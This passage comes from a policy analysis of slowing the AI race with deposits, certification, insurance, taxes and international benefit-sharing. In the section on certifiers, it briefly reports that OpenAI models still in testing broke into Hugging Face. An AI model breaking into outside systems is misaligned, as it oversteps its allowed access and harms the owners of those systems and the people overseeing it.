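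The deposit could also be much smaller than the table suggests. Tan's formula applies the penalty only after a disaster, but in the written proposal a developer loses its deposit for any release without a certificate. With a 20% chance of disaster, losing 40 for certain deters a developer as much as a penalty of 200 charged only if disaster occurs.

A penalty for causing a disaster would also reduce risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A plain 50% tax left the risk of disaster at 22.9% in that model. If the winner also lost a deposit worth a tenth of the prize when its system caused a disaster, the same equations give a risk of 17.5%. A deposit worth half the prize would lower it to 7.9%. Unlike the tax, a deposit makes only winning less attractive, because the loser cannot forfeit one.

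Tan warns that a developer might willingly give up its deposit if winning the race brought complete dominance. Tan therefore suggests combining deposits with sharing the prize.

### Who certifies and who can afford it

A deposit makes AI safer only if the certifier can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems. It also cites a June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not properly evaluate the leading models. The analysis attributed this to developers restricting access to some models and to public tests becoming too easy. Certifiers would need access inside the laboratories, and someone other than the laboratories should choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and they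 gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

The rules would also have to cover unreleased models. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a deposit tied to release would have made no difference.

Large deposits would favor rich companies. If the law required a $50 billion deposit for two years and the custodian paid 4% interest, a company that could borrow at 5% would lose about $1 billion, but a young laboratory whose investors want 20% a year would lose about $16 billion. The government could reduce this problem by basing the deposit on how dangerous a system is. Weil would set compulsory insurance requirements the same way, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice of his February talk.

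Tan also suggests catastrophe bonds, which let outside investors put up the money. The investors receive extra interest but lose their investment if a specified event occurs. If they saw a 1% chance each year of losing a $50 billion bond, they would want at least $500 million a year in extra interest. At 5%, they would want at least $2.5 billion, so a careless developer would pay more.

However, these bonds are a poor way to stop a developer from releasing a system without a certificate, because the developer would decide whether to break the rule but the investors would lose the money. The bonds would work better if investors lost their money after an accident of a certain size, and the developer lost its own deposit for releasing a system without a certificate.

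### Liability and insurance in 2026

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by preparing to exclude it. CSIS reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. There are now three standard exclusions for generative AI, and the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation (Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs.

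Pricing the risk is difficult because insurers have little experience of it. In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. CSIS lists known losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong information from an airline's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

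The laboratories have very little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which would pay for 0.003% of a $10 trillion disaster. Specialist insurers offer other companies at most $25 million to $50 million each. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

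The law has not filled the gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised European directive on defective products covers software and AI, but CSIS expects it to produce few successful claims before 2030. In Britain, most people harmed by an AI system would have to prove negligence. American developers also limit what they owe their business customers. OpenAI's standard contract caps its total liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, though the company separately protects customers against some copyright claims.

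CSIS worries that insurance exclusions will slow AI adoption. It wants better data, licensed checks and eventually a federal guarantee so that insurance can speed adoption up. For a government trying to slow the race, the exclusions affect the wrong companies. They mainly discourage ordinary businesses from using AI, while the laboratories can keep racing uninsured because neither American nor European law requires them to insure against a catastrophe.

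## Companies that can move and countries that compete

A government can tax only the developers within its reach. If one country acts alone, its companies may move part of their business abroad, or they may stay and lose the race to a company that pays no tax. A government can often prevent the move by itself, but it needs other governments' help to keep untaxed competitors from gaining an advantage.

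### What a company can move

Reported profit moves fastest, because a company can shift it with a contract between two of its subsidiaries. Intellectual property is nearly as mobile. In 2015 a few multinationals moved patents and similar assets to Ireland, and the country's measured output rose by about a quarter that year, though the work people did there changed little.

A company can also change its nationality. The American medical-device maker Medtronic became Irish in 2015 by buying an Irish company, while its managers stayed in Minnesota. This is harder for a very large company, because American law generally still treats the new company as American if the old one's shareholders end up with at least 80% of it. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so to stop being American it would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than about $440 billion,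 and very few are that large.

These moves leave researchers and chips in the country, so they don't give another country the lead. But they make the tax ineffective, because investors who expect the winner to report its profits in Bermuda will keep investing as much as they would without the tax.

A laboratory can't move a data centre it has already built, but it can build the next one abroad. In 2025 OpenAI agreed with local partners to build a large one in Abu Dhabi. The site needs an enormous supply of electricity, which can take years to arrange. An American laboratory that built abroad to avoid a tax would still need an export licence from Washington for the most advanced American chips.

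People move slowly, though some move more readily than others. In a 2016 study of the most successful 1% of inventors, Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva found that when the share of income that inventors could keep after income tax in a country rose by 1%, the number of these top inventors there rose by about 1% among foreigners but only 0.03% among natives. American AI laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, and a tax that cut the value of those researchers' shares might lead some of them to leave.

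Customers stay where they are, whatever a developer does. Most plans for taxing multinationals across borders therefore start from them.

### One country taxes and the other does not

Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100, one in country A and one in country B, and only A introduces a 50% tax without deductions. After tax, the prize is worth 50 to A's company and 100 to B's. In the contest model, if the after-tax prizes are V₁ and V₂, the first company spends V₁²V₂/(V₁+V₂)² and the second spends V₁V₂²/(V₁+V₂)². Each company's chance of winning is its after-tax prize divided by the sum of the two. The table gives new calculations from these formulas.

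| Two rivals, prize of 100 | A's company spends | B's company spends | Total | Chance that B's company wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| A taxes its own company at 50% | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 67% |
| Both countries tax at 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
| A taxes both companies at 50% on profits from its own customers (40% of the market) | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

When A acts alone, its company cuts spending by 56%, but total spending falls by only 33%. B's company also spends slightly less, because a weaker opponent is easier to beat, but its expected gain rises from 25 to 44.

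With more companies, the untaxed one does speed up. If three companies compete and the two in country A pay the tax, the third raises its spending from 22.2 to 24, and its chance of winning rises from 33% to 60%. Total spending still falls by 40%. In this model, a tax in one country therefore slows the race, but it also makes that country's companies much less likely to win.

Whether the tax also makes the race safer depends on whether the taxed side is ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a tax slows the leader enough to shrink its lead from 0.3 to 0.1. Its safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. A tax on the follower would widen the lead and reduce the risk. American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones, so a heavy American tax that China didn't match could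 slow the race but make it more dangerous.

This is the strongest argument against acting alone, and opponents usually make a weaker one. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, for example, told Bloomberg Government that any "AI excise tax" would hurt innovation and competitiveness. He is probably right about a tax heavy enough to slow a race, but his claim applies much less to a small one, such as the 3% tax on AI revenue in Casar's bill.

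### Keeping the race even

The last row of the table shows one response, in which A taxes the profits that both companies earn from customers in A. The companies' chances stay equal, but spending falls by only 20%, because 60% of the market is elsewhere. If countries with 80% of the customers joined in, spending would fall by 40%, which is more than A could achieve by taxing its own company.

A large home market also makes the tax harder to escape. A company that stopped selling in the United States to avoid a 50% tax would lose the half of its American profit that it could have kept. A threat to leave would be more serious after the race, when a company with the only advanced AI could threaten to cut off hospitals and banks that depended on it. A government might give in.

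American and Chinese developers don't share a market evenly. In 2025, for example, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in China. Suppose A's company would earn 60% of its profits in A and B's company only 10%. A 50% tax on profits from A's customers would then leave A's company a prize of 70 and B's company a prize of 95. B's company would have a 58% chance of winning, which is still more than even but better for A than 67%.

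A country could also even things up by controlling chip exports. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and making them depends on a few suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. If A taxed its own company at 50% and export controls doubled what B's company paid for compute, each company would buy 12.5 units of compute, the same as if both countries had adopted the tax.

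Export controls can take the form of a charge. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue. If Nvidia passed the full charge on, the price would rise by a third. In the example, a rival that bought all its compute this way would have a 60% chance of winning instead of 67%. But controls encourage the other country to make its own chips, and smugglers get around them. A government that used controls to protect a heavy tax would be relying on them to work for a decade or more.

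### The 15% minimum tax

Governments already cooperate to some extent in taxing multinationals. The main agreement in force sets a minimum tax of 15% on groups with revenue above €750 million, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains. A group that reports $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5% owes a top-up of 10%, or $1 billion. The low-tax country can collect this. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

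Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025. A year later, 147 countries and territories accepted a compromise, according to *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that hosts the talks. For financial years from 2026, only the low-tax country can collect the top-up from a group with an American parent. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes such groups' profits robustly enough.

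The exemption is open to other countries with similar tax systems. Only the United States had qualified when Wolters Kluwer published *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, which named China, India and Brazil as possible applicants. The countries have promised to review the arrangement by 2029.

The most useful part of this system for an AI windfall tax would be the rule that lets other governments collect when the winning company's home country refuses, but American companies are now exempt from it. The system's rate is also far too low for a windfall tax, and it applies equally to ordinary and extreme profits.

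The minimum tax offers some evidence about whether companies leave to avoid tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenue gains from it, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. A company has less reason to leave a tax haven when most of the alternatives charge 15% too. This is encouraging for a tax that many countries adopt together, although a 50% rate would be a much harder test.

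The compromise may speed up the race in one respect. Wolters Kluwer explains that countries can now give tax breaks for research or investment without triggering the top-up. These tax breaks can equal up to 5.5% of a group's payroll in the country or of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets there, whichever is higher. If a one-gigawatt data centre loses $10 billion in value each year, a country could offer its owner $550 million a year in tax breaks to attract it.

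### Taxing profits where the customers are

The other half of the 2021 deal would suit AI better. It would let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' excess profits where their customers are. In exchange, governments would give up digital services taxes, according to the OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023). Countries settled most of the details but missed the deadline for a final agreement, as International Tax Review's *Amount A deadline passes without agreement* reported.

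Talks have restarted slowly. In April 2026 members of the group that steers them wanted to return to the subject but had no timetable, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reported that in May the G7 countries hoped for no more than a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of the year. By the autumn, countries had asked the OECD to draw up a plan for further work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, which the campaign group Tax Justice Network, in *UN tax convention* (2025), calls the biggest change ever to global tax rules. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025.

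Even if countries revived the 2021 deal, it would hardly reduce the reward for winning the AI race. A developer with $200 billion in revenue and $100 billion in profit would have $80 billion in profit above 10% of revenue. The deal would let its customers' countries tax a quarter of that, or $20 billion, and at a rate of 25% they would collect $5 billion. But the deal aims to prevent double taxation, so the developer's home country would have to give up much of that amount in its own tax. Because the deal determines which government collects the tax, an AI windfall tax would have to be added separately, at a much higher rate. It could still reuse the deal's rules for locating customers.

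About 170 countries have a value-added tax (VAT), which already applies to many digital services where the customer lives. Bray told Bloomberg Government that extending VAT to more of these services would be better than a new tax on AI. This would raise revenue but do little to slow a race. Businesses can generally reclaim the VAT they pay, so the tax would miss most AI sold to companies.

### Digital services taxes and American threats

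Some governments have stopped waiting for a global deal. More than a dozen countries have digital services taxes, which usually take a few per cent of the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users. On November 21, 2026, the European Council's president, António Costa, proposed one for the whole European Union. The tax would take 3% of revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and sales of user data, and raise about €5.9 billion a year, according to *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026).

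That list doesn't include selling access to AI models, so Google would pay on its advertising but Anthropic might owe nothing. Adding AI to the list would make little difference to the race. If the developer with $100 billion in profit earned $50 billion of its revenue in Europe, it would owe $1.5 billion.

The proposal needs the support of all 27 member states. Kitson (2026), in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, reported that France, Italy, Spain and Denmark favor such taxes and Germany is open to the idea, but Ireland and others object. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American lobby group, still called the tax "proposed" on December 4 in *U.S. Consumer Watchdog Slams Proposed European Digital Services Tax* (2026).

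Even this small tax has prompted a very large threat. In June 2026 Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, regardless of existing trade deals, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, roughly 90 times what the tax would raise. Similar pressure worked on Canada, which dropped its own digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

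Trump may find the threat harder to carry out now. In February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and their replacement could last only 150 days (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*). But he has other powers. In November his administration proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU and China, over industrial overcapacity (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). More investigations are coming, including one into "digital discrimination".

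Some Europeans have become less afraid. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, quotes a diplomat as saying, "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" Still, if a country risks a trade war by taxing advertising revenue at 3%, it would risk much more by taking half the profits of America's most valuable companies.

None of these arrangements could support an AI windfall tax in late 2026. The United States wouldn't need them to tax its own laboratories, since it can already tax American companies on income they earn abroad. But it would need other countries to tax those laboratories' foreign rivals. Other countries would need either American consent or enough unity to act without it.

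### Governments that want to win

A government may want advanced AI for its armed forces, its intelligence agencies or its prestige, and a tax on profits doesn't affect these motives. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, and nobody expected it to make money. In 2024 China created a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, mainly to strengthen its chip industry rather than to make a profit.

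A government also keeps the tax it collects from its own companies. If a country's laboratory wins a prize of 100 and pays half in tax, the country as a whole still has 100. The tax weakens the laboratory's incentive to win but not the government's, and the government can return the money to the laboratory as contracts or subsidies. Taxes on laboratories in both countries would therefore slow a race between companies more reliably than a race between states.

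A payment to another country, by contrast, reduces the national prize. Suppose two governments compete for a prize of 100, of which 40 is money and 60 is military power. If they agree to split the money equally, the winner has 80 and the loser 20. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 100 to 60, and each government spends 15 on the race instead of 25. To close the rest of the gap, they would have to share some of the power as well, for instance through joint control of the most capable systems or guarantees not to use them against each other.

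### A share for countries that hold back

Governments could also pay a country to stay out of the race. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth $10 trillion and would spend $500 billion trying. Its expected gain is $500 billion, so it should accept any share above 5% of the prize to hold back. If it valued the military advantage at another $10 trillion, its expected gain would be $1.5 trillion, and it would want 15%. If it also thought there was only a 50% chance that the winner would pay, it would want 30%, so distrust can raise the required share as much as the military motive does.

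*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 Lawfare article by Cullen O'Keefe, proposed a bargain of this kind. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that also acted safely, and use their control of chips to stop others from undercutting them. The Windfall Clause report, on which O'Keefe was the lead author, is mainly about companies, but it defines "firm" broadly enough to include a nation, so the clause could in principle bind governments too. The report also gives a strong reason for poorer countries to want a share of AI's benefits, which is that AI may take away the advantage of cheap labor that earlier countries used to industrialise.

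*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of sharing: resources such as compute, access to AI systems, and money. Compensating a country with chips would give it the means to join the race. Access to a finished model is safer, and the supplier can withdraw it if the country breaks the agreement. But relying on this access also makes the country dependent on a rival, so a proud or powerful country may refuse it.

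The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Most countries accepted, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons for years. A similar bargain over AI might keep new countries out of the race without slowing the two countries leading it.

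Neither leader has offered the other anything like this. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting the technology become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The American plan published that week, *Winning the Race*, proposed exporting American AI systems to allies. Both governments want to supply AI to other countries, which would bring them customers and influence, but neither plan rewards a rival for slowing down.

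Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks.

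Although these points concern control of AI rather than who gains from it, they could make a later bargain over its benefits easier. A country will pay a rival to hold back only if it can check that the rival has done so. Inspecting chips and data centres to enforce guardrails would provide much of the evidence it needs.
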